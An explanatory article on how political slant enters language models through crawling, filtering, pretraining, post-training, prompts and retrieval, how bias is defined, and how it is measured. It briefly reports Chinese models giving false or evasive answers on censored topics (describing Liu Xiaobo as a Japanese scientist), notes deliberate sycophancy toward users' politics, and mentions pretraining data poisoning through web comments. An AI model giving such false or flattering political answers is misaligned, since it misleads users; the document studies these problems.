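# Ideological and structural bias in language model training data, and its effect on public opinion

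## How a political viewpoint can enter a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, appends it and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that companies have trained further to hold a conversation. What a model writes about politics depends on the text it learned from, the later training its developer designed, and the text it receives along with the question. People make decisions about all three, and most of these decisions have nothing to do with politics but can still tilt the answer to a political question.

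The question "Should rents be controlled?", for example, is partly about facts (how a cap on rents affects the supply of flats) and partly about whose interests should come first, so it has no single correct answer.

### Writing and crawling

A political viewpoint can first enter a language model through what people choose to publish. A page about rent control may exist because a think tank was running a campaign, a city had a new law to explain, or a landlord kept a blog. People who own no website can also add text to the corpus, the collection of documents a model learns from. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that comments under web articles can survive collection and filtering. A government that scripts news for many outlets also adds to the corpus, whether or not it has language models in mind.

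Site owners then decide who may copy the page, usually through robots.txt, a small file that lists which crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may visit. Compliance is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined these files for 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the outlets rated neutral, 58.0% disallowed GPTBot, the crawler that gathers training text for OpenAI, compared with 19.6% of the left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of the right-leaning ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports a similar gap by reliability: 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

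Publishers block AI crawlers mostly for financial reasons. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites* quotes a search manager at the Telegraph, who explained that publishers get almost nothing in return for letting the bots in. If crawlers obey the blocks, new training text will contain less of the neutral reporting on rents and relatively more partisan comment, without anyone having chosen that result. This is structural bias, a slant that comes from which texts exist, are free to collect and survive filtering. The effect is limited because a block does not delete copies from earlier years, and because some publishers admit OpenAI under a licence while refusing its rivals. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list the Wall Street Journal and Le Monde among them.

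Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit with about 18 staff, funded mainly by the family foundation of its founder, Gil Elbaz. It gives its archives away, and it cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of them. The archive for August 2026 holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). This is still only part of the web, and the crawler favours addresses close to the core of the web's network of links, so a national newspaper's page on rents is more likely to be collected than a tenants' newsletter. The crawler also collects far more English than any other language.

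### Filtering

Raw web crawls consist largely of duplicates, menus and spam, so developers discard most of the material. Few companies publish how they do this, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for the institute's model of the same name. The developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering by length, symbols, repetition and language (English only) left 38.7 billion. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion, of which 3.15 billion reached the final mix, or about one in eighty of the original documents.

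Only the last of these cuts involves taste. The Olmo team trained a small classifier to score "quality", using chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from an online forum as good examples and a sample of ordinary web text as bad ones. Within each of 24 topics, including politics, they dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeated the best 5% up to seven times. This rule probably favors an economist's patient explanation of rent control over a tenant's furious post, even though the team didn't train the classifier to score political views. The team set each topic's share by training many tiny models on different mixtures and choosing the mixture that did best on question answering, mathematics and code. This procedure, which did not aim for political balance, greatly increased the share of science and software pages.

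*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) was an early paper to argue that any filter of this type reflects some view of what good writing is. According to *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, one widely copied filter can overrepresent writing typical of wealthier and more educated people. Wealthier people are less likely to be tenants. The same guide reports that the filter's scores do not match other marks of quality, such as factual accuracy or winning a Pulitzer Prize.

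Other filters have a stated purpose. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model trained on English and Chinese text, reports using a classifier to detect "policy-prohibited data" in web pages. Depending on the policy, such a classifier can remove abuse or an entire subject. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) includes only public-domain and openly licensed text, which excludes ordinary copyrighted newspaper columns regardless of quality. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting political balance in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus they sampled.

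### What pretraining does with the text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each piece of text in the corpus from the pieces before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make this penalty smaller.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a corpus contains 100 sentences beginning "Rent control", of which 70 go on to say that it reduces the housing supply and 30 that it protects tenants. If the model gives the first continuation probability $p$ and the second $1-p$, its average penalty is

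$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.7$. The share of a claim in the text becomes its probability in the model. Nothing in the formula refers to who is right.

Real models generalise across wordings, so the match is looser than this, but the effect of repetition is well established. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls it the most widely corroborated result in research on what models memorise, and *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that each tenfold increase in the number of times a passage appears adds about the same amount to the chance of memorising it. Removing duplicates weakens the effect for copied text, but does much less when a hundred authors make the same argument in their own words.

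The consistency of claims in the training data affects what a model learns, separately from their frequency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would assign the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters, tiny by current standards) assigned it 59.0%. When all the errors followed one false rule, the share was 48.8%, so the model did not favor the correct solution. In a related test on models of up to 3 billion parameters, errors that followed a learnable pattern reduced the correct share to about 43%. One false rule was an exception and received less probability than the correct solution,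 and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

These results come from arithmetic problems, so applying them to politics is a guess, though a reasonable one. An organisation that repeats one account of rent control in consistent wording leaves a pattern in a corpus that is easier to predict than the writing of a thousand people who dislike the policy for different reasons. Where a political question concerns values, there is also no correct answer that training could favour.

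### The language of the question

When someone asks a language model about rents in Spanish, Spanish-language passages in its training data influence the answer most, because they most resemble the question. Those passages were written largely by people who live under Spanish or Latin American housing law. Tests of factual knowledge are consistent with this. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) tested models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that a model could often produce a fact in one language but not in another. In *MultiLoKo* (2025), models answered questions of local interest better in most other languages than in English, even though they were stronger in English overall.

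*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) cites mounting evidence that models represent much of what they know in a form common to all languages. It therefore looks for a cause of the gaps between languages other than separate storage of knowledge for each one.

The best evidence on political text is more recent and harder to interpret. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Only 12% of the variation was systematic, and the rest came from how the researchers happened to word the request. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%. The language of the request therefore affected the answer, but no language leaned one way on all topics,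 and the pattern matched the cultural values of the countries concerned no better than chance.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model. Given "Should rents be controlled?", it may well produce four more essay questions, because more questions often follow such a question in its corpus. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In the Olmo recipe, which is fairly typical, the model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs in which one answer is marked as better, and then is trained on automatically scored tasks.

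The developer decides which examples to use and what counts as a better answer. A company can make these choices with politics in mind, for instance by rewarding answers that present both sides of the rent debate, or that follow a government's line. A political leaning can also enter by accident, if the people who judge the answers find one side's case better argued. Developers also train models on text from other models, which can pass an older model's leanings on to a newer one.

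Researchers disagree about how much of a slant arises at this stage. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their finished versions. They described invented incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of an aircraft, and measured the probability each model gave to each country as the one that had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven had moved in the direction one would expect from the maker's home country, though by very different amounts. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in favour of China, and was the only model to end up clearly pro-China. The sample is small (a simple count of directions gives p = 0.125), and Bladon and Bent concede that base models may have leanings that a forced choice does not reveal.

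Ceron and colleagues studied policy issues such as welfare and migration and found that most base models already matched the stances in their training data. Both results can be true. Arguments over welfare are common on the web, while a model may need more specific training to favor one country over another in a made-up incident.

### Instructions and retrieved pages

A developer can also change a model's answers without any training by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. The developer might use it to tell the model to stay neutral on contested policy, or to treat a certain newspaper as unreliable. The prompt is ordinary text, so a single employee can rewrite it in minutes. Users do not normally see it.

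A political viewpoint can also enter through retrieval, in which the system looks up web pages while answering. A search engine's ranking then determines which pages it uses to answer a question about rent control, for example. Site owners also have influence, because they can block the crawlers used for retrieval separately from those that collect training data. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, the news-technology body IPTC found that 38.1% of the roughly 500 publishers it tracks block OpenAI's training crawler, but only 20.0% block its search crawler. Press Gazette found that seven of the 50 biggest news sites allowed every AI crawler it checked. These sites were a mixed group that included Fox News, GB News, The Independent and Politico.

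After retrieving sources, the model has to combine them. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models favour some types of source when sources conflict, but that repeating a claim can override this preference. In one small model, extra training and a prompt about credibility removed most of the effect of repetition. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that repetition had less influence when the retrieved pages openly disagreed, and that the pages placed first had an outsized influence. If three sites carry the same press release against rent control and it appears first in the results, it may influence the answer more than one careful study further down.

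### The argument in five premises

The worry is that a slant in the training text will shift public opinion. That conclusion depends on five premises, each of which could be false.

1. **The data are slanted.** A fair sample of what models learn from, including the post-training examples, would refute this if no side came out ahead of a stated baseline.
2. **The slant passes into answers.** This fails if models trained on differently slanted text give the same answers.
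3. **The answers reach people on political matters.** Usage records would refute it if people hardly ever asked about politics or received political content.
4. **The answers change what those people think.** The test is an experiment, and the premise fails if people assigned at random to slanted answers end up with the same views as people who got balanced ones.
5. **The changes add up instead of cancelling.** This is false if the shifts fade, or if they push different people in opposite directions so that the average stays where it was.

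The first premise is less essential than it looks. If Bladon and Bent are right, a nearly neutral base model can acquire a slant in post-training, and a system prompt can add one to any model. Showing that web text was balanced would therefore rule out only one source of slant.

The fifth is easy to overlook. If user $i$ receives a push of $s + e_i$, where $s$ is the same for everyone and $e_i$ varies around zero from user to user, then the $e_i$ cancel out over millions of people and $s$ remains. A small common slant can therefore matter more than large erratic ones. Amayuelas and colleagues found some sign of a common slant. When asked to argue each side on gender, immigration and climate change, all 11 models were uneven in the same direction. Bladon and Bent's results suggest that on questions between countries, the push may instead depend on where the model was made. If so, it could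 add up among users in one country and work against the push on users in another.

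## What counts as bias in a political answer

Two people can disagree about whether the same answer on rent control is biased because one expects it to reflect what voters want and the other expects it to reflect what economists have found. The first two premises of the argument, that the data are slanted and that the slant passes into answers, have no definite meaning until someone specifies what the data and answers are being compared with.

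### Direction and origin

Ideological bias is a slant toward one set of political values, whatever its cause. "Structural bias" describes how a slant arose, so a single answer can have both.

A model might favour a larger welfare state because of its pretraining data or because of its post-training. Ceron and colleagues sampled the main pretraining corpus of Olmo 3 and counted 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. If the model's lean came from that surplus, the bias is ideological in direction and structural in origin. If the developer instead rewarded pro-welfare answers during post-training, the bias is ideological only. The model might write exactly the same sentence in both cases, so nobody could tell the two apart from the answer alone.

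Media researchers drew this distinction long before chatbots existed. Wikipedia's article *Media bias* gives the example of incumbent politicians, who get extra coverage because newsrooms consider their actions newsworthy, without any editor making an ideological decision.

Ceron and colleagues mostly describe models as having a "stance" rather than a "bias", because readers tend to assume a bias needs correcting. Centrism is also an ideology, they point out, so a model that always takes the middle position has a stance too.

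### Coverage, falsehood, enforcement and omission

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu found three meanings of bias in earlier research: an unbalanced representation of reality, a distortion of facts, and the enforcement of one ideological perspective. They add that leaving information out can contribute to all three.

When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate who called for an end to single-party rule, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. This is false, and anyone with an encyclopedia can check it. When asked about internet censorship in China, a model wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. A fact-checker checking each sentence might pass this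 answer, although it leaves out the main thing the user wanted to know. A third reply, about Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist, said that no official Chinese information identified him as a democracy activist and that everyone should obey the law. This comes close to enforcing a viewpoint, because only official information counts as evidence in the answer.

An answer can be unbalanced even if everything in it is true and it leaves out nothing obvious. For example, an answer on rent control might give four sound arguments against it and one in favour. Whether that is unfair depends on how many good arguments each side has, which is much harder to establish than a fact such as Liu Xiaobo's nationality. Omission is also hard to judge, because every answer leaves out nearly everything that could be said. A reasonable test is whether the missing fact would have changed a reader's judgement.

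### Four baselines

Under one possible baseline, a model is neutral if its opinions match the spread of opinion among some group of people. Researchers often compare models with opinion surveys, but a majority can be wrong about a fact, and *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observes that nobody has argued that the spread of public opinion is neutral.

Another standard is equal treatment of the main parties or sides. Amayuelas and colleagues applied a version developed at Anthropic, in which a language model acting as judge is given a request to argue for a policy, the matching request to argue against it, and both replies. It assesses whether the pair is even-handed, then rates how fully each reply complied and how much it hedged. Subtracting the "for" score from the "against" score shows which side's request got the less compliant or more hedged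 reply. The test doesn't require deciding which side is right, but a model could pass by writing equally good propaganda for both. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) applies the idea differently, scoring an answer from 1 to 5 by where it falls between a left-wing and a right-wing sample text, with 3 as "balanced". The midpoint depends on the samples, so a more extreme right-wing text would move it to the right.

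A third baseline is expert consensus, or what most specialists on the subject have concluded. The last is silence, on the theory that a model that expresses no opinions cannot slant anyone else's. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes, which counts in their favor under the silence baseline. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) treats refusing to give a perspective the user has requested as a failure of neutrality, so similar refusals could count against them under its rules.

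The four baselines give different results on the same questions:

| Question | Views of the population | Equal treatment of the main parties | Expert consensus | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do humans cause climate change? | Mostly yes, with as much doubt as the public has | In the United States, the Democratic and Republican accounts at equal length | Yes | Withholds a settled fact |
| Should rents be controlled? | Yes, wherever caps are popular | The cases for and against at equal length | Caps tend to shrink the rental supply and to protect sitting tenants; no ruling on which matters more | Withholds the evidence along with the verdict |
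| Is Taiwan part of China? | Opposite answers in Taipei and Beijing | Depends on whether the parties are two governments or Taiwan's own political parties | Taiwan governs itself; lawyers dispute its status | Endorses neither claim |
| Is China an autocracy? | Yes in the United States; largely no in China, going by surveys there | Yes in the United States, where both parties agree; no in China, where one party rules | Yes | Withholds a standard classification |

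A model answering questions about climate change cannot both treat opposing views equally and follow expert consensus. These two standards conflict less on rent control, because economists can estimate how a cap affects housing supply but cannot settle whether tenants' security is worth the lost supply.

Taiwan is harder, because the choice of which population or parties to count largely determines the answer. A poll of everyone on both sides of the strait would include about sixty mainlanders for each person in Taiwan. Stray (2025) notes in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that Google Maps handles such cases by drawing different borders depending on the user's country. A chatbot that did the same would be neutral in each place, but its answers would differ between countries. A developer also cannot simply sample opinion from Chinese text, because, according to Pan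 and Xu, the Chinese government censors views on Taiwan that depart from its own.

There is little dispute about whether China is an autocracy. The leading academic datasets that classify governments list it as one because nobody can vote its rulers out. Willingness to use the word, however, varies between countries.

Raters can agree on a written baseline and still disagree about how to apply it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) gave four language models a detailed definition of neutrality that called for fair and proportionate treatment of all significant viewpoints and no exaggeration of fringe ones. All four gave the same rating to only 34% of the Wikipedia texts and 14% of those from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Their ratings were within a point of each other for 91% of the Wikipedia texts and 86% of the Grokipedia texts, so the definition helped,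 but not enough to settle close calls.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no model can achieve it. According to the paper, every reply to a political question takes some position. Even a policy of hearing all sides rests on tolerance and civility, which some movements reject. The political spectrum has no neutral point, since the moderate view between left and right is also a political view. Declining to answer is not neutral either, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. The paper also argues that nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are too uncertain to measure and a developer's true intentions are hidden.

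They add technical premises to these philosophical ones. People with opinions select the training text and judge the answers. A model also picks its words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a one-sided reply. Stray saw this when he repeatedly asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer concluded that it was not a fundamental example, another that the evidence suggested it might be, and a third listed arguments on both sides.

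These premises are not equally strong. Randomness matters least for public opinion, because pushes that vary from user to user largely cancel. The difficulty of confirming neutrality shows only that nobody can certify it. The claims about position-taking and the missing midpoint are harder to answer, and they seem to rule out absolute neutrality. But it is still possible to show that one answer on rents favours landlords more than another does. Fisher and colleagues accept this, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They also allow that a narrower kind may be possible, in which the reasons given for a political principle do not assume that one way of life is best.

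According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the political philosopher John Rawls distinguished between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, argued that no one could satisfy all three together, and gave up on neutrality of effect because institutions such as schools inevitably influence the social climate.

Stray reaches the same conclusion about chatbots with a thought experiment. Suppose a developer measured how far each conversation shifted users' voting intentions and trained the model to bring that shift to zero. The model would learn to hide, dispute or lie about any good argument that might change someone's mind. A model that informs people will therefore persuade some of them, so the fact that people changed their minds after using a chatbot is not by itself evidence that the chatbot was slanted.

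### Approximations and what they cost

Refusing to answer is the simplest approximation of neutrality. It is clear and safe, but it gives the user no information. Fisher and colleagues point out that refusal can do harm, such as by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights, and that a model is biased if it refuses one side more often than the other. A softer approach is to give related information instead of a direct answer. For example, a model asked what share of a budget should go to schools might describe the ages of the pupils. If it instead reports the current share, some readers will take that as approval of it.

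Presenting a range of views gives the user more information. Doing this within one answer makes replies long, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. The views can also be spread across models, as they are across newspapers, with each model openly biased in its own way. Users would then need to know how each model leans, and Fisher and colleagues judged in 2025 that most models leaned the same way. The same researchers also consider a model that mirrors each user's politics. This is deliberate sycophancy, and it would reduce people's exposure to opposing views.

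A fair summary is the most developed option. Stray proposed choosing the answer that both sides approve of equally and as highly as possible, which he calls maximum equal approval. It adapts Wikipedia's policy, under which the parties to a dispute need only agree that an article presents their views fairly. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the average approval that two opposed groups give to an answer $y$. First discard every answer that some other answer beats with one group without doing worse with the other. From the set $\mathcal{P}$ that remains, choose

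$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|.$$

Without the first step, an answer that everybody hated equally would qualify.

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed issues. They adapted the questions from Reddit posts and scored approval from 0 to 1. Answers written for the conservative side averaged 0.74 among conservatives and 0.48 among liberals, while those written for the liberal side averaged 0.75 among liberals and 0.47 among conservatives. A "balanced" answer, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs, averaged 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals. The standard answers from xAI's Grok were just as even, at 0.60 and 0.61, but on these averages they would be eliminated at the first step because both groups rated the balanced answer higher. The balanced answer came out best on 60% of the issues.

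People's approval of a model fell fairly little, by under 10% on average, when its answers stopped favoring their side. Some groups' approval fell much more, such as 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on police funding. These readers disliked seeing the other side represented at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin."

Equal approval is also open to the objection, made by critics of formal equality, that treating unequal groups alike preserves the existing order. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and that people often dispute which side has more power. This reply is fair when the small group has little power, but it is weaker when the group is wealthy, as large landlords are.

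### False balance

False balance means presenting an issue as evenly balanced when the evidence mostly supports one side. Every method that includes several views risks it. Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They expected direct answers, but the model laid out several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases. That may be sensible for the right to paid holidays, but it is not for freedom from slavery.

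Stray and colleagues limit the problem by asking whether people favour carbon taxes, a question of values, and not whether climate change is happening. They also suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust. They expect equal approval to push models toward accuracy, because readers will mark down misleading arguments from the other side. They have not tested this, and there is reason to doubt it on climate change, because readers who reject the science will mark down an accurate answer. The answer with equal approval would then fall somewhere between the evidence and the denial.

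The rule for deciding who counts as a side has the same weakness. One proposal would allow $k$ sides in a population of $n$ people and guarantee representation to any like-minded group of at least $n/k$ people. With four sides, a quarter of the population is enough. Because the rule considers only the size of a group and not the evidence for its views, a mistaken belief is represented once enough people hold it.

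*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* takes a more promising approach by setting a different standard for each type of question. A model should answer a "should" question by presenting the views in a balanced way, without steering the user. If a question has a false premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting. Writing one side's case faithfully counts as neutral if the user asks for it. A model may call a matter complicated only if the content of its answer shows that it is. Under these rules, a model states plainly that humans are causing climate change, but presents both sides on rent control. The political dispute then becomes how to classify each question. A Chinese official would probably classify "Is China an autocracy?" as a loaded question, while a political scientist would classify it as a factual one.

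### True statements that one party dislikes

If expert consensus is the baseline for facts, a true statement is not biased merely because it annoys one party. *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* describes a US government purchasing memo that requires models to be both truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. *AI’s Political Architecture* argues that someone has to decide when neutrality matters and when seeking the truth requires a model to take a stance.

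There is some evidence that training a model to be truthful can make it less politically neutral. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, on several popular collections of true and false statements. These reward models tended to favour left-leaning statements. One explanation is that the left is right more often on the facts that these collections cover. Another is that the people who compiled them chose facts or wordings that appeal to the left. The result alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and Fulay and colleagues raise the question of what such datasets represent.

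The second explanation is plausible because, as Stray notes, a writer can deceive using only facts, by omitting some, cherry-picking others or framing them to suggest a conclusion. The human causes of climate change are awkward for parts of the American right, and the effect of rent caps on housing supply is awkward for parts of the left. A model that states both plainly is reporting the evidence. If it states the climate finding plainly but adds caveats to the finding on rent caps that the research does not justify, it is slanted, even if every sentence is true.

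## How the political slant of a model is measured

The oldest way to measure a language model's politics is to give it a quiz written for voters. Researchers have since added comparisons with opinion surveys, analysis of longer texts, and ratings by members of the public. In the United States, studies using each of these four methods usually find that models lean left by default. The size of the lean depends on the method, and telling the model in one sentence who is asking can reverse it.

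### Questionnaires

Before major elections, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes the Wahl-O-Mat, an online quiz that matches voters with parties. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave its 38 statements to several open models and told them to answer only "Yes", "Neutral" or "No". They coded these answers as 0, 1 and 2, and computed the match between a party and a model as

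$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,|A_s-B_s|\right),$$

where $A_s$ is the party's answer to statement $s$, $B_s$ is the model's, and $N$ is the number of statements. An identical answer counts as 1, an opposite answer as 0, and a "Neutral" against a "Yes" or "No" as one half.

They gave each party imaginary seats in proportion to its match with the model, then averaged the seats' positions in the chamber to get a single left-right score. Every model scored left of centre. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% of the way to the left end, and the largest averaged 22%. The scale follows the parliament's seating plan, so its centre is where the Greens sit, and the real parliament scored 37% of the way to the right end. Language also affected the answers, with one model, S1, answering "Neutral" 21 times in German and never in English.

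The most widely used quiz is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and places the respondent on an economic and a social axis. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, recount that Hartmann and colleagues used it in 2023 to place ChatGPT among left-libertarians, and that later audits mostly reached the same result. They also found that agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 of the statements and the left-wing answer to 20, so a model that agreed with everything would score slightly to the right. A tendency to agree therefore cannot explain the left-wing scores.

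A more serious objection to multiple-choice tests is that people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) pointed to earlier evidence that a model's multiple-choice answers often conflict with what it writes when it can answer freely. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on matched questions in seven newer open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and still found a gap. The scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of cases, so a multiple-choice test gives only some indication of what a model will write.

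A single left-right score also combines questions that should be measured separately. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue for several axes, partly because closed models scored as much more culturally progressive than open ones. One axis does not capture people's opinions either. Stray and colleagues found that their American participants' views on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal-conservative divide.

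### Comparison with survey respondents

A survey comparison replaces the quiz's scoring key with the answers of real people. Suppose a survey question has four ordered options, and the answers are divided as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Democrats | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

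The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one row into another. It is calculated from running totals of the shares, added from left to right. After the first, second and third options, the model's totals are 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90, and the Democrats' are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. The gaps are 0.10, 0 and 0.05, which sum to 0.15. Dividing by three, so that the largest possible distance is 1, gives 0.05. The Republicans' totals are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, so their gaps from the model are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.30, and the distance is 0.37. On this question, the model is much closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

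This measure takes the order of the options into account, so "agree" counts as closer to "strongly agree" than to "strongly disagree". It also penalises consistency, because no single answer can match a divided group. If the model always chose "strongly agree", the most popular Democratic answer, its distance from Democrats would rise to 0.25 and its distance from Republicans to 0.67. Which party the model is closer to is therefore usually more informative than the distance itself.

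Törnberg and Schimmel applied the method to 1,540 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans between 2017 and 2021. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, all since overtaken by newer models. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that most divided the parties. All six also scored left of centre on the Political Compass Test and on a Pew quiz.

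### Analysis of written texts

Röttger and colleagues built their test from 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", taken from things people had asked chatbots to write. They combined these with 212 political issues, each in neutral, positive and negative wordings, to make about 2.49 million prompts. A second language model then sorted each reply into one of six classes: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or mixed, mostly against, only against, or a refusal.

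Röttger and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, which gave the same class of reply at least half the time on more than 70% of the neutrally worded issues. Often that class was "neutral", and some of the one-sided results are welcome, such as consistent opposition to domestic violence. For 20 issues, they could compare the models with American voters who had volunteered their views on a website. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of them. On some issues, the models were more one-sided than either party. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, for example, while every model was clearly against it. The score is the same whatever the cause of a model's position. Röttger and colleagues note that a model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to be fair and kind, and not because Democrats support it.

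The accuracy of this method depends on the model that sorts the texts. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning and recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Deciding whether a text supports a named policy is easier. Röttger and colleagues checked their classifier against human labels and found that it almost never confused support with opposition.

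Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, applied the method in Sweden before its September 2026 election. They gave six models 107 policy proposals, mostly from Swedish voter quizzes, in 77 writing tasks and three wordings, which produced about 148,000 texts. ChatGPT's model took sides least, with mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral resembled one another, while Grok differed on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), Grok scored +1.22 on requiring school and health staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03.

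The Social Democrats, a centre-left party, were closest to all six models, although Grok was practically as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a press release from Chalmers University of Technology, describes most of the models as near the middle of Swedish politics.

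That conclusion needs some caution. Bruinsma and colleagues coded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never as 0. A model that wrote only perfectly balanced texts would score 0 every time. Its distance from a party would equal the average strength of that party's positions, so it would come out closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever their direction. This probably affects the result for ChatGPT's model most.

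The models also tended to support whatever the prompt proposed. No model wrote mostly against any neutrally worded proposal. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals come from opposite sides of Swedish politics. The wording may explain this, because one of the "neutral" prompts was for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". The clearest finding is that Grok opposed the first gender proposal and strongly supported the second, which a habit of agreeing cannot explain. Two people are due to check a sample of the automatic labels, but they have not finished.

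### Ratings by users

A fourth method is to ask the public to judge the slant of models' answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. One answer, from an Alibaba model, was that the death penalty should be abolished because "human life is always valuable". It did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

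*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) objects to human ratings because people sometimes give insincere, "expressive" answers to send a partisan message, and it proposes an automated test instead. Such answers could explain why Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but not why Democrats saw a left-wing slant at all, since they had no obvious partisan reason to report one. Hall also concedes that raters may see slant in a factually correct answer.

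Stray and colleagues asked participants how much they approved of each answer, instead of how slanted it seemed, and did not tell them which model had written it. GPT's default answers had the largest gap, with an average approval of 0.72 among participants on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama had smaller gaps in the same direction. Grok's average was nearly even, but only because its leanings on different issues cancelled out. Liberals rated its answers on abortion and universal basic income higher than conservatives did, and conservatives gave the higher ratings on deportation and taxing the wealthy. On school vouchers, conservatives rated most models' default answers higher than liberals did.

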